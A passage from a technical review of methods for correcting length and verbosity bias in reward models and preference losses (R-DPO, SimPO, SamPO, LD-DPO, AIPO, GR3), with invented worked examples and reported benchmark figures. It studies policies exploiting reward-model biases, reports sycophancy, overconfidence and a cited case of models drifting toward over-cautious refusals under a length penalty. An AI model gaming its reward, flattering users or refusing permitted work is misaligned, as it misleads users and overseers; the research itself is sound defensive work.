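| Original reward | 2.4 | 2.0 | +0.4 |
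| Fitted reward at that length | 1.7 | 1.1 | +0.6 |
| Corrected reward | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.2 |

The correction reverses the preference, lowering A's chance of winning on the Bradley-Terry scale from 60% to 45%. If half of the curve's rise reflects better content, roughly as in the invented audit, the correction should subtract only 0.3 from A's lead, which leaves A with a 52% chance of winning.

Like a pooled correlation, a curve fitted to all prompts at once mixes in differences between prompts. Subtracting each prompt's averages before fitting the curve avoids this problem. If the curve then rose by only 0.2 between the two lengths, A would stay ahead by 0.2.

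### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues also correct finished reward models, but they change the internal representation from which the model computes its score. They collected correct answers to school mathematics problems from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaging 171 words, and had the same model expand them to about 477. For each reward model, they averaged the final internal activations over the long versions and over the short ones. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$, known as a probe. They then remove that direction from the activation $h$ of every new response:

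$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

If the score is a linear function of the activation with weights $w$, this changes the reward by $-(w^{\top}p)(p^{\top}h)$. Verbose responses lose reward if the reward model rewards verbosity ($w^{\top}p > 0$) and gain reward if it penalizes it, so the same procedure can correct either bias. It assumes that the reward model represents verbosity mostly along one direction, and that little useful information lies along that direction.

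The test measured how often each reward model scored a correct answer above a wrong one, with the correct answer either concise or verbose:

| Reward model | Concise, before | Verbose, before | Concise, after | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |

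The probe removed most of the two newer models' penalty on verbosity. DeBERTa's gap also closed, but only because its accuracy on verbose answers fell sharply. It could not recognise correct answers even before the probe, and its earlier score of 83.7% came from preferring long answers.

A direction found on mathematics prompts may not suit other prompts. On RewardBench 2, which covers many subjects, DeBERTa's pooled rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067, but AllenAI-Llama-8B's rose from 0.369 to 0.441. The increase fits the formula, because removing a penalty on verbosity raises the rewards of long responses even where those rewards were already high. Fein and colleagues think the increase repairs an overcorrection, as intended. A pooled correlation can't confirm that, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on the benchmark fell from 79.8% to 77.9%.

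They got better results with new probes built from the kind of prompts they wanted to correct. On 512 AlpacaEval prompts with 64 candidate responses each, the average size of the within-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04 across the five reward models. The length-controlled win rate of the selected responses rose for four of the five, and the probes also did better than Huang and colleagues' calibration. But the original correlation was already small, so this was an easier test than a strongly biased reward model would be.

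### Which results apply to same-generator pairs

Researchers have tested all of these approaches, except the simple length term, on both a model's own samples and other data. But the two kinds of test often measured different things.

| Method | Tests on a model's own samples | Tests on other data |
|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | PPO | Correlation and accuracy on HH-RLHF |
| ODIN | PPO and ReMax | Correlation and accuracy on human-written replies |
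| FiMi-RM | Best of 8 and GRPO | Accuracy on HH-RLHF |
| Response-conditioned model | PPO | Accuracy on human-written replies rewritten by GPT-4o |
| Probe | Mathematics answers and best of 64 | Correlation and accuracy on RewardBench 2 |

LOESS calibration and the probes were both evaluated with the best-of-64 test. FiMi-RM's accuracy figures on HH-RLHF are more relevant here than ODIN's figures on OpenAssistant, because HH-RLHF is close to same-generator data.

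The reinforcement learning results show that a corrected reward model can lead to shorter or better answers, but not how often it still picks the longer of two samples with equal content. A developer can measure that by scoring the content-matched pairs from the audit with both the old and the corrected reward model. In the invented audit, the longer response won 58.5% of those pairs. A corrected reward model should pick the longer response in close to 50% of them, and still prefer it in most pairs where the longer one is better.

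## Changing the policy's training objective

DPO trains the chat model directly on the preference pairs, so there is no separate reward model to correct, but the developer can change the loss. Some changes penalize the model for every token, which works against a length preference in the labels. Others change how the loss sums over tokens, because DPO's sum can favour longer responses even when the labels don't. In reinforcement learning, the developer can subtract a length penalty from the reward or scale the reward down as responses get longer.

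### Charging for each token

R-DPO, the length-regularised version of DPO that Park and colleagues propose, subtracts a charge of $\alpha$ per token from the reward. The training goal becomes

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha\lvert y\rvert\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The best policy has the same form as in ordinary DPO, with the charge included:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,(r(x,y)-\alpha\lvert y\rvert)/\beta}$$

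Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \alpha\lvert y\rvert + \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The normalising term cancels within a pair, as before, but the length term stays unless the two responses are equally long. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

$$\mathcal L_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)+\alpha(\lvert y_w\rvert-\lvert y_l\rvert)\big)\Big]$$

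The length term works as a penalty despite its plus sign. When the longer response won, the term already accounts for part of the win, so the model learns less from that pair. This is the length term from the reward-model loss in the previous section, applied to the implicit reward.

The effect shows in the weight that each pair has in the gradient:

$$w = \sigma\big(-[\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)+\alpha(\lvert y_w\rvert-\lvert y_l\rvert)]\big)$$

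At the start of training, both implicit rewards are zero. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the two responses have 300 and 200 tokens, the length term is +1 or −1. The pair then has a weight of 0.27 if the labeller chose the longer response and 0.73 if the labeller chose the shorter one. Without the term, the weight is 0.50 in both cases.

The right value of $\alpha$ depends on how much the labeller overvalues length. Suppose every pair has a gap of 100 tokens and the longer response wins 62% of the time, as in the invented audit. The longer response's log-odds of winning are 0.49, so an $\alpha$ of 0.0049 would cancel the whole dependence on length. But the audit attributed only 0.27 to length itself. An $\alpha$ of 0.0027 would remove that part and leave the advantage that longer responses get from better content. An $\alpha$ of 0.01 would overshoot, and the model would learn to write shorter responses,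 because at the start of training the 38% of pairs with a shorter winner would have a total weight of 0.28 (0.38 × 0.73), against 0.17 for the other 62%.

Park and colleagues tested R-DPO with their 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF and the TL;DR summaries, using GPT-4 to compare the model's answers with the chosen responses in the data. With $\beta$ held fixed, R-DPO made the answers much shorter and left the win rates about the same. Ordinary DPO can also keep answers short if $\beta$ is large, so it is more useful to compare the two methods at equal length. R-DPO with a smaller $\beta$ produced answers of the same length and won more often, by close to 20% on HH-RLHF and 15% on TL;DR. A model can therefore move far from its reference model without becoming verbose.

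R-DPO also benefited more than ordinary DPO from longer training. On HH-RLHF, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data. R-DPO kept improving over two passes, finishing with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO learns length quickly and then fails to learn subtler features.

With a strong length penalty, R-DPO made the correlation between implicit reward and length negative on the dataset's own responses, but the correlation was strongly positive at every $\alpha$ tested on answers that the trained model wrote itself. Part of this positive correlation is automatic, as explained earlier, but it would still matter to a developer who wants to label the next round of on-policy pairs with the implicit reward, as DICE does.

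Lu and colleagues had less success with R-DPO. When they trained a model of the same size on HH-RLHF, R-DPO's answers averaged 246 tokens and ordinary DPO's 250, and R-DPO had the lower win rate. A different $\alpha$ could explain the discrepancy between the two groups' results.

### The same charge over repeated on-policy rounds

Iterative length-regularised DPO (iLR-DPO) uses the R-DPO loss in each on-policy round, with the latest model as the reference. In an experiment on openchat-3.5, Liu and colleagues added the length penalty only from the second round on, when the model began to generate its own preference pairs.

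| Round | Source of the pairs | Charge per token | Average answer (characters) | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 1,376 | 17.7% | 12.4% |
| 1 | Existing dataset | None | 2,058 | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| 2 | The model itself | 0.02 | 1,938 | 42.1% | 41.7% |
| 3 | The model itself | 0.02 | 2,045 | 50.5% | 50.3% |

Without the length penalty, answers reached about 5,600 characters by the third round. With it, they stayed near 2,000 characters while the length-controlled win rate rose by 21 points, so nearly all of the improvement after the first round came without longer answers.

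A length penalty of 0.02 per token is strong. With a gap of 100 tokens, the starting weight is 0.12 if the longer response won and 0.88 if the shorter one did. Since the answers still didn't get shorter overall, the labels or the training procedure must have strongly favoured longer answers. With a less biased labeller, the same penalty could make answers too short.

The results were weaker on other tests. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests, iLR-DPO scored 20.7%, above the 18.1% for iterative DPO without the length penalty but below the 22.1% for a single round of DPO. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 73.7% after the first round to 66.4% after the second. The second round introduced both the length penalty and the model's own pairs, so either could have caused the drop.

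### Averaging over tokens

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, introduced, changes how the loss counts tokens. It drops the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\lvert y_w\rvert}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)-\frac{\beta}{\lvert y_l\rvert}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

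The constant $\gamma$ is a target margin. The loss keeps increasing the chosen response's lead in score until that lead exceeds $\gamma$. The gradient is also divided by length, so a 300-token response no longer contributes more than a 200-token one simply because it has more terms.

In some of their comparisons, Meng and colleagues used pairs in which both responses came from the same model. They sampled five responses to each prompt from the chat model before training it, scored them with a reward model, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Each cell below gives the average answer length in characters on AlpacaEval 2, then the length-controlled win rate.

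| | Mistral-7B, PairRM labels | Llama-3-8B, PairRM labels | Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,676; 17.1% | 1,920; 26.0% | 1,920; 26.0% |
| DPO | 1,808; 26.8% | 1,883; 40.3% | 2,000; 48.2% |
| R-DPO | 1,784; 27.3% | 1,854; 41.1% | 1,933; 48.0% |
| SimPO | 2,193; 32.1% | 1,825; 44.7% | 1,777; 53.7% |

SimPO had the best length-controlled win rate in each comparison, but it gave the shortest answers with Llama and by far the longest with Mistral. R-DPO's answers were only 1% to 3% shorter than DPO's. Meng and colleagues tuned every method for benchmark performance, which may have led them to choose a length penalty for R-DPO that had little effect on length.

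The averaging is important to SimPO. Removing it lowered Mistral's length-controlled win rate from 32.1% to 19.1%, partly because the model started to write long, repetitive passages. Even so, the average answer became slightly shorter on AlpacaEval 2, at 2,067 characters, though it grew from 539 to 679 tokens on Arena-Hard.

Those tests used a single round of training. For AIPO, Shen and colleagues trained the 12-billion-parameter model Mistral-Nemo for several rounds on pairs it had written itself, with 20,000 pairs per round labelled by PairRM. They tuned each loss separately. With SimPO, the model's scores rose quickly, but its answers grew much longer than with DPO and the other losses. They concluded that length normalisation alone is not suitable for self-generated pairs in iterative training.

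Averaging over tokens removes the advantage that a response gets from having more tokens to add up, but it doesn't change the labels. If the labeller tends to pick the longer response, the loss still falls when the model gives longer responses a higher average token probability than shorter ones.

Suppose two responses always have the same quality and the longer one wins 62% of the time. Without the margin, SimPO's loss is lowest when the two scores differ by 0.49, the log-odds of 62%. With $\beta$ at 2.5, the longer response's average log-probability per token has to be about 0.2 higher. A model can reach that difference by making features of long answers, such as another list item or a closing summary, more likely and an early stop less likely. In the next round it writes longer responses, and the labeller again prefers the longest.

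SimPO also has no reference model to keep the length of answers steady, and it can make them too short as well as too long. When Lu and colleagues trained a small model with SimPO on HH-RLHF, its answers averaged 15 tokens, and many left out necessary content. One answer was just "Sure!" where the dataset's chosen response offered to provide links.

### Comparing equal amounts of text

SamPO keeps the reference model and DPO's sum, but compares the same number of tokens from each response. If the responses have $T_w$ and $T_l$ tokens, Lu and colleagues take $T_m = \min(T_w, T_l)$ and draw that many tokens at random from the longer one. The difference in implicit reward becomes

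$$\Delta = \beta\sum_{t \in S_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w^t \mid x, y_w^{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w^t \mid x, y_w^{<t})} - \beta\sum_{t \in S_l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l^t \mid x, y_l^{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l^t \mid x, y_l^{<t})}, \qquad \lvert S_w\rvert = \lvert S_l\rvert = T_m$$

where $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sampled positions. In the earlier example, where every token had a log-ratio of 0.01, SamPO samples 200 of the longer response's 300 tokens, and both sums are 2.0.

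On average, the sampled sum equals $T_m$ times the response's mean log-ratio, so SamPO is closely related to averaging. Lu and colleagues also tried using the true average for each response, multiplied by the mean length of the two responses. With Tulu2, this gave a length-controlled win rate of 14.5%, compared with 17.6% for SamPO. They argue that averaging hides variation among tokens, though the two versions also differ in scale.

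On HH-RLHF, SamPO cut the average answer from DPO's 250 tokens to 113 and raised the win rate against the starting model from 74% to 83%. On TL;DR it also won more often than DPO, but its summaries were longer, at 70 tokens instead of 54, so correcting the sum doesn't guarantee shorter text. In a larger test with a 72-billion-parameter model, human annotators found 78% of answers acceptable after training with SamPO and 72% after DPO.

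LD-DPO, the loss from *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, discounts the excess instead of sampling. Liu and colleagues call the length of the shorter response the public length, $l_p$. Each token up to that point counts in full, and later tokens count only by a factor $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$\log\hat\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{l_p}\log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \eta\sum_{i=l_p+1}^{\lvert y\rvert}\log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

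This replaces the ordinary log-probability in the DPO loss. With $\eta$ at 0.5, a 300-token response paired with a 200-token one counts roughly as if it had 250 tokens. With $\eta$ at 1, the loss is plain DPO. The best $\eta$ was 0.3 for Llama2-13B-Chat, 0.5 for Llama3-8B-Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models are less sensitive to length, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

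Across six models, training with LD-DPO instead of DPO shortened answers on the two main benchmarks by 8% to 38%. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, discounting the excess tokens only in longer chosen responses reduced the average answer on AlpacaEval 2 from 393 to 352 tokens. Discounting them only in longer rejected responses reduced the average to 351, and doing both reduced it to 308. It is surprising that discounting excess tokens in rejected responses shortened answers, because DPO lowers the probability of those tokens, which should discourage length. One possible reason is that they include the marker that ends a response, so lowering its probability may teach the model not to stop.

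Two studies compared these losses on the same chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with UltraFeedback pairs. Each cell gives the AlpacaEval 2 length-controlled win rate and average number of tokens, in that order.

| Loss | Lu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.9%; 421 | 38.3%; 326 |
| DPO | 23.2%; 422 | 40.2%; 393 |
| R-DPO | 27.4%; 377 | 41.1%; 318 |
| SimPO | 31.3%; 375 | 39.1%; 374 |
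| SamPO | 32.0%; 375 | 40.8%; 368 |
| LD-DPO | – | 44.0%; 308 |

The starting values differ, so results can only be compared within a column. Each team found its own loss best, and they disagree about whether SimPO is better than R-DPO. Liu and colleagues tried ten values of $\eta$ for LD-DPO but report only one setting each for R-DPO and SimPO, which probably makes LD-DPO look better by comparison. Every corrected loss gave a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO, except SimPO in the second column.

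UltraFeedback's pairs come from different models, so these figures may not carry over to pairs from a single model. SamPO, LD-DPO and R-DPO are all identical to DPO when the two responses are equally long, and differ little from it when the gap in length is small. If a model's answers grow longer after training on pairs of nearly equal length, these losses can do little to prevent it, and the developer should look for another cause.

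### Using the reference model's opinion

Shen and colleagues designed AIPO for pairs of nearly identical responses, because they suspect that DPO trains the model too hard to separate them. AIPO also accounts for how the reference model ranks the pair. Let $s_\theta$ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under the model in training, and let $s_{\text{ref}}$ be the same difference under the reference model.

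The difference in implicit reward in ordinary DPO is $\beta(s_\theta - s_{\text{ref}})$. AIPO gives $s_{\text{ref}}$ extra weight and adds a term for the likelihood of the chosen response:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{AIPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta-(1+c)\,s_{\text{ref}}\,]\big) - \frac{\lambda}{\lvert y_w\rvert}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The extra part, $c\beta s_{\text{ref}}$, is a margin that varies from pair to pair. It is positive when the reference model assigns a higher probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one, which gives the pair more weight; pairs with the opposite ranking get less. The margin alone made both responses less probable during training, and the likelihood term counteracts this for the chosen response.

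The margin partly works as a length penalty, because longer texts have lower total probability. In the Mistral-7B pairs described earlier, the average log-probability per token was about −0.27, so responses of 300 and 200 tokens would have totals of about −81 and −54. If the labeller chose the longer one, $s_{\text{ref}}$ would be −27. With $c$ at 0.05 and $\beta$ at 0.1, both within the range that Shen and colleagues tried, the margin shifts the logistic's input by 0.135. The starting weight is then 0.47 if the longer response won and 0.53 if the shorter one did. R-DPO would give the same weights with a penalty of about 0.0014 per token, a seventh of the 0.01 in the earlier example.

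The resemblance is only partial, because the correlation between $s_{\text{ref}}$ and the length gap was −0.47, so the margin also depends on wording. When two responses are equally long, AIPO gives more weight to a win by the one the model was already more likely to write. This may filter out some mistaken labels, but it could also slow learning from better answers of a kind the model rarely produces, and do nothing to correct the model's existing formatting habits.

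In the iterative tests, the margin gave scores competitive with the other losses and much shorter answers than SimPO. Adding the likelihood term improved the scores further at a given length, although it hardly helped ordinary DPO. Answer length still grew by different amounts in the final models. AIPO's Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 1,977 characters on AlpacaEval 2, close to the 1,920 that Meng and colleagues measured before training. Its Mistral-7B averaged 2,423, up 45% from 1,676, though still below the 2,736 of a public Mistral model trained with iterative DPO. AIPO's weak penalty on length apparently could not prevent this growth in a model prone to longer answers.

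### Penalties in reinforcement learning

GRPO's comparisons are all on-policy, since each group of responses comes from the current model. The obvious way to control length is an additive penalty, which lowers each reward according to the response's length before the comparison. If the reward model overvalues every token by the same amount, subtracting that amount for each token removes the bias exactly.

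The drawback is that a response earns the same discount for being short whether it is good or bad. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found that with every penalty strength they tried, the model mostly learned to write less, and its task reward suffered. Their alternative, group relative reward rescaling (GR3), multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

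$$\hat R(x,y^{(i)}) = R(x,y^{(i)})\cdot\frac{1}{1+\kappa\,\ell^{(i)}/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\ell^{(i)}$ is the length of response $i$, $\bar\ell$ is the average length in its group, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty compares each response with others to the same prompt, it isn't larger for questions that need long answers than for those that need short ones.

The following invented group has an average length of 400 tokens. The additive penalty is 0.17 times $\ell/\bar\ell$, and $\kappa$ is 0.33.

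| Invented response | Reward | Length (tokens) | With additive penalty | With GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and short | 0.90 | 300 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Good and long | 0.90 | 500 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Poor and short | 0.10 | 300 | −0.03 | 0.08 |
| Poor and long | 0.10 | 500 | −0.11 | 0.07 |

With the additive penalty, writing 200 fewer tokens raises the reward by about 0.08, whether the answer is good or poor. With GR3, it raises the reward by about 0.08 for a good answer but only 0.01 for a poor one, so the model gains little by shortening its answers before they are good.

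This protection is weaker when all the responses in a group are about equally good. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies whatever differences remain. If all four responses above had a reward of 0.10, they would differ only in length, and the short ones would get the same advantage as if all four had a reward of 0.90. Li and colleagues discard groups in which every response gets the maximum reward, but near-ties are common among samples from one model, and a chat reward model's continuous scores rarely tie exactly.

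To set $\kappa$, they require that a response with the group's best reward and average length still score at least the group average after rescaling. They test several values early in training and keep the largest one that meets this condition in at least 99.9% of cases. They chose 0.33, which reduces the reward of a response 10% longer than average by about 2.4% relative to one of average length. With $\kappa$ at 1, answers became much shorter but improved little over the starting model.

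The chat experiments used two Qwen3 models trained with a Skywork reward model. The table gives the score on each benchmark, then the average number of tokens.

| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6; 1,139 | 40.1; 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8; 2,374 | 33.9; 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR3 | 85.9; 1,377 | 44.1; 859 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2; 1,171 | 50.2; 778 |
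| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6; 2,343 | 53.5; 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR3 | 92.8; 1,178 | 55.8; 765 |

Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's Arena-Hard answers, while GR3 left it almost unchanged and achieved a higher score. The extra text evidently did little to raise the score. During GR3 training, answers first grew and then shrank once the reward levelled off, as expected from a penalty that strengthens with the reward.

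These chat results compare GR3 only with GRPO without a penalty. A well-chosen additive penalty might have narrowed the difference. GR3 also leaves the reward model unchanged. It offsets the reward model's bias toward length by favoring shorter responses, and it would apply the same preference if the reward model were unbiased. A developer who has already corrected the reward model should therefore recalibrate $\kappa$ or omit the rescaling.

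### Matching the objective to the cause

Only some of these methods extend to formatting. R-DPO's derivation works for any penalty that the developer can compute from a response, so a penalty per bold phrase or list item could replace the penalty per token. SimPO, SamPO and LD-DPO have no equivalent, because they correct how the loss counts tokens, which isn't what causes a labeller's preference for bold text. All of these methods are poorly suited to hedging, as penalised labels were, because they don't account for whether the answer is right.

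A loss that corrects only the sum over tokens will do little to counter a labeller's bias. A per-token penalty may hide a flaw in that sum without fixing it.

| Objective | Source of bias it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| R-DPO | A length preference in the labels | The charge is the same for every prompt, whatever length the prompt calls for |
| iLR-DPO | A length preference that compounds over on-policy rounds | As for R-DPO, and a fixed charge may not suit every round |
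| SimPO | DPO's sum over tokens | Any length preference in the labels, with no reference model to limit drift |
| SamPO | DPO's sum over tokens | Any length preference in the labels |
| LD-DPO | The longer response's excess tokens in DPO's sum | Most of any length preference in the labels |
| AIPO | Large updates on nearly identical pairs | Most of any length preference in the labels, since its implied charge is small |
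| GRPO with an additive penalty | A reward model's length preference | Poor answers gain as much from being short as good ones |
| GR3 | A reward model's length preference and the growth it causes during training | The reward model's bias itself, and a strong effect of length when rewards are nearly tied |

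## Checking whether a correction worked

A corrected reward model may show no correlation with length on the audited pairs and still train a worse chat model. The correlation describes only the audited responses, and training moves the chat model towards responses that the audit did not cover. A correction can also weaken the influence of one feature, such as length, while another, such as a confident tone, shifts in its place. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

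### How correcting length moves other features

Suppose the original reward includes a bonus of $a$ per token, and the correction removes exactly that bonus. By the same first-order approximation that linked the length gap to output length earlier, the average of any other feature $f$ in the trained model's answers changes by about

$$-\frac{a\,\mathrm{Cov}(L, f)}{\beta}$$

where $L$ is length and the covariance is among the starting model's responses to the same prompt. As an invented example, let $a$ be 0.001, $\beta$ 0.1 and the standard deviation of length 60 tokens. The correction then shortens the average answer by 36 tokens. If stated confidence has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and a correlation of −0.3 with length, average confidence rises by 1.8 points, although nobody changed how the reward model treats confidence. The covariance depends on the starting model, so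 an audit of another model's responses can't predict the shift.

Adding a hedge to a finished answer and measuring the change in score is a more direct check. With the invented reward model that rewarded extra words and penalised hedges, adding a seven-word hedge lowered the score by 0.23. After a perfect length correction removes the reward for extra words, the same hedge lowers the score by 0.30.

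### A length penalty that cost accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested for such shifts by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They did four runs at each penalty, with different random seeds and 600 steps per run.

They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer and states how likely it is to be right. They also measured sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user who is wrong, by questioning the model's answers and counting how many correct ones it abandoned.

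| | Before training | No penalty | 4 per 100 tokens | 8 per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUROC of confidence as a sign of correctness | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Correct answers abandoned when questioned | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

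Training without a penalty left TriviaQA accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed it. Overconfidence, measured as confidence minus accuracy, grew from 24 to 43 points, and 15 of those 19 extra points came from lower accuracy.

The strongest penalty, 8, overcorrected for length. Training without a penalty lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, but the penalty of 8 made them 22 tokens shorter than they were originally. The penalty of 4 returned them to about their original length, and its four-point drop in accuracy was within the margin of error. A penalty calibrated to the reward model's actual bias might therefore have done little harm. At a penalty of 8, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29% to 52%, which suggests that the four runs differed a lot.

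The result also comes from one small model, one reward model and one form of penalty, with responses capped at 256 tokens during training. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model's bias against hedging caused the change, or whether the model refused more questions. They cite a related result from Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, which used the same kind of penalty with PPO on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Answer quality still fell late in training, and the models shifted towards over-cautious refusals. This side effect differs from overconfidence, and the evidence for it came from reading examples, with no measured comparison against unpenalised training.

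Sycophancy showed no consistent trend in the GRPO runs, but it may still be worth monitoring because a length penalty could favour it. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt.

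### Two corrections on five reward models

Lamparth and colleagues also re-evaluated two published corrections: LOESS calibration, which subtracts a fitted length curve, and the verbosity probe from Fein and colleagues. Five reward models each picked the best of 64 Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct responses to every prompt. The test used 512 prompts from AlpacaEval and 807 school math problems from GSM8K.

By the pooled measure, LOESS worked very well on AlpacaEval. The average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, where best-of-N selection actually compares responses, the results were much worse:

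| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval | Win rate against uncorrected picks | Within-prompt correlation, GSM8K | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
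| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

The win rates are length-controlled. After the correction, all four newer reward models had a negative correlation on AlpacaEval, and in three of them it was larger in magnitude than before. On GSM8K, all four ended with a larger positive correlation.

The pooled curve mixes in differences between prompts, which probably explains both results. For example, if the pooled slope is 0.005 per token and the within-prompt slope is 0.001, subtracting the pooled curve leaves a within-prompt slope of −0.004. In mathematics, the hardest problems tend to get long, wrong answers, so the pooled curve may slope downwards, and subtracting it would then reward length.

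A small within-prompt correlation doesn't guarantee success either. The probe brought AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation on AlpacaEval from −0.061 to −0.011, but the responses picked after the correction won only 46.2% of comparisons with the uncorrected picks, the worst result for either method.

Most of these win rates are within two points of 50%, so the practical harm was small. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both the probe paper and the re-evaluation, so the comparison of the two methods is not independent. They ran LOESS at only one strength, the default, and a weaker setting might have avoided some of the overshoot.

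### What audited responses can't settle

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a model trained with the original reward to one trained with the corrected reward. They check whether the answers improved and whether any irrelevant feature other than the targeted one changed.

| Quality of answers | No other feature moved | Another feature moved |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Success | Success with a side effect |
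| Unchanged | No effect | Substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The paper's first theorem shows that scores computed on the audited responses cannot always determine the outcome of a correction, even if they use the true quality of each response. The proof uses four cases with the same audited responses, reward model and correction, so any such score is identical in all four. The cases differ only in the starting model, but their outcomes are different.

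In the construction, the original reward is length plus confidence plus quality, all in standard units, and the correction removes length. Training reaches the best policy for each reward. With $\beta$ at 1, and the one free number in the proof set to 0.25, the four cases are:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
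|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The correlations are computed across the starting model's own responses. If that model's longer responses tend to be better, removing the reward for length makes its answers worse.

The word "substitution" is a little misleading here, because the definition counts a change in either direction. In the second and third cases, confidence falls even though the reward still increases with confidence, so the second bias has shrunk. This doesn't undermine the theorem, because a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence would make confidence rise instead. But an auditor should report the direction of each change as well as its size.

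The theorem proves that audit scores can fail completely, but not that they usually do. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment, also described by Lamparth and colleagues, with ten reward models trained on labels of varying noisiness. Ranking accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with those of PPO. Such scores are useful for discarding bad reward models but too imprecise for approving a correction.

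The proof also needs audited responses that differ from the starting model's own samples, so it does not cover a fully on-policy audit. With $K$ samples $y_k$ from the starting model for a prompt, a developer could estimate the average of a feature after training by reweighting them:

$$\mathbb{E}[f] \approx \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(y_k)\,e^{r(y_k)/\beta}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{r(y_k)/\beta}}$$

This estimate is unreliable when $\beta$ is small, and the two responses in an ordinary pair are far too few for it. At $\beta = 0.02$, a reward lead of 0.1 multiplies a response's weight by about 150, so one or two samples determine the whole estimate.

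The second theorem shows that a developer who also has the responses of both trained models can classify the outcome correctly, given a true measure of quality and a list of the features that should not count. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by exactly those measurements. The assumptions are hard to meet, since nobody has a perfect measure of quality and a feature missing from the list can shift unnoticed. The classification also uses only averages, so it would miss a model that became more confident on medical questions and less confident on history.

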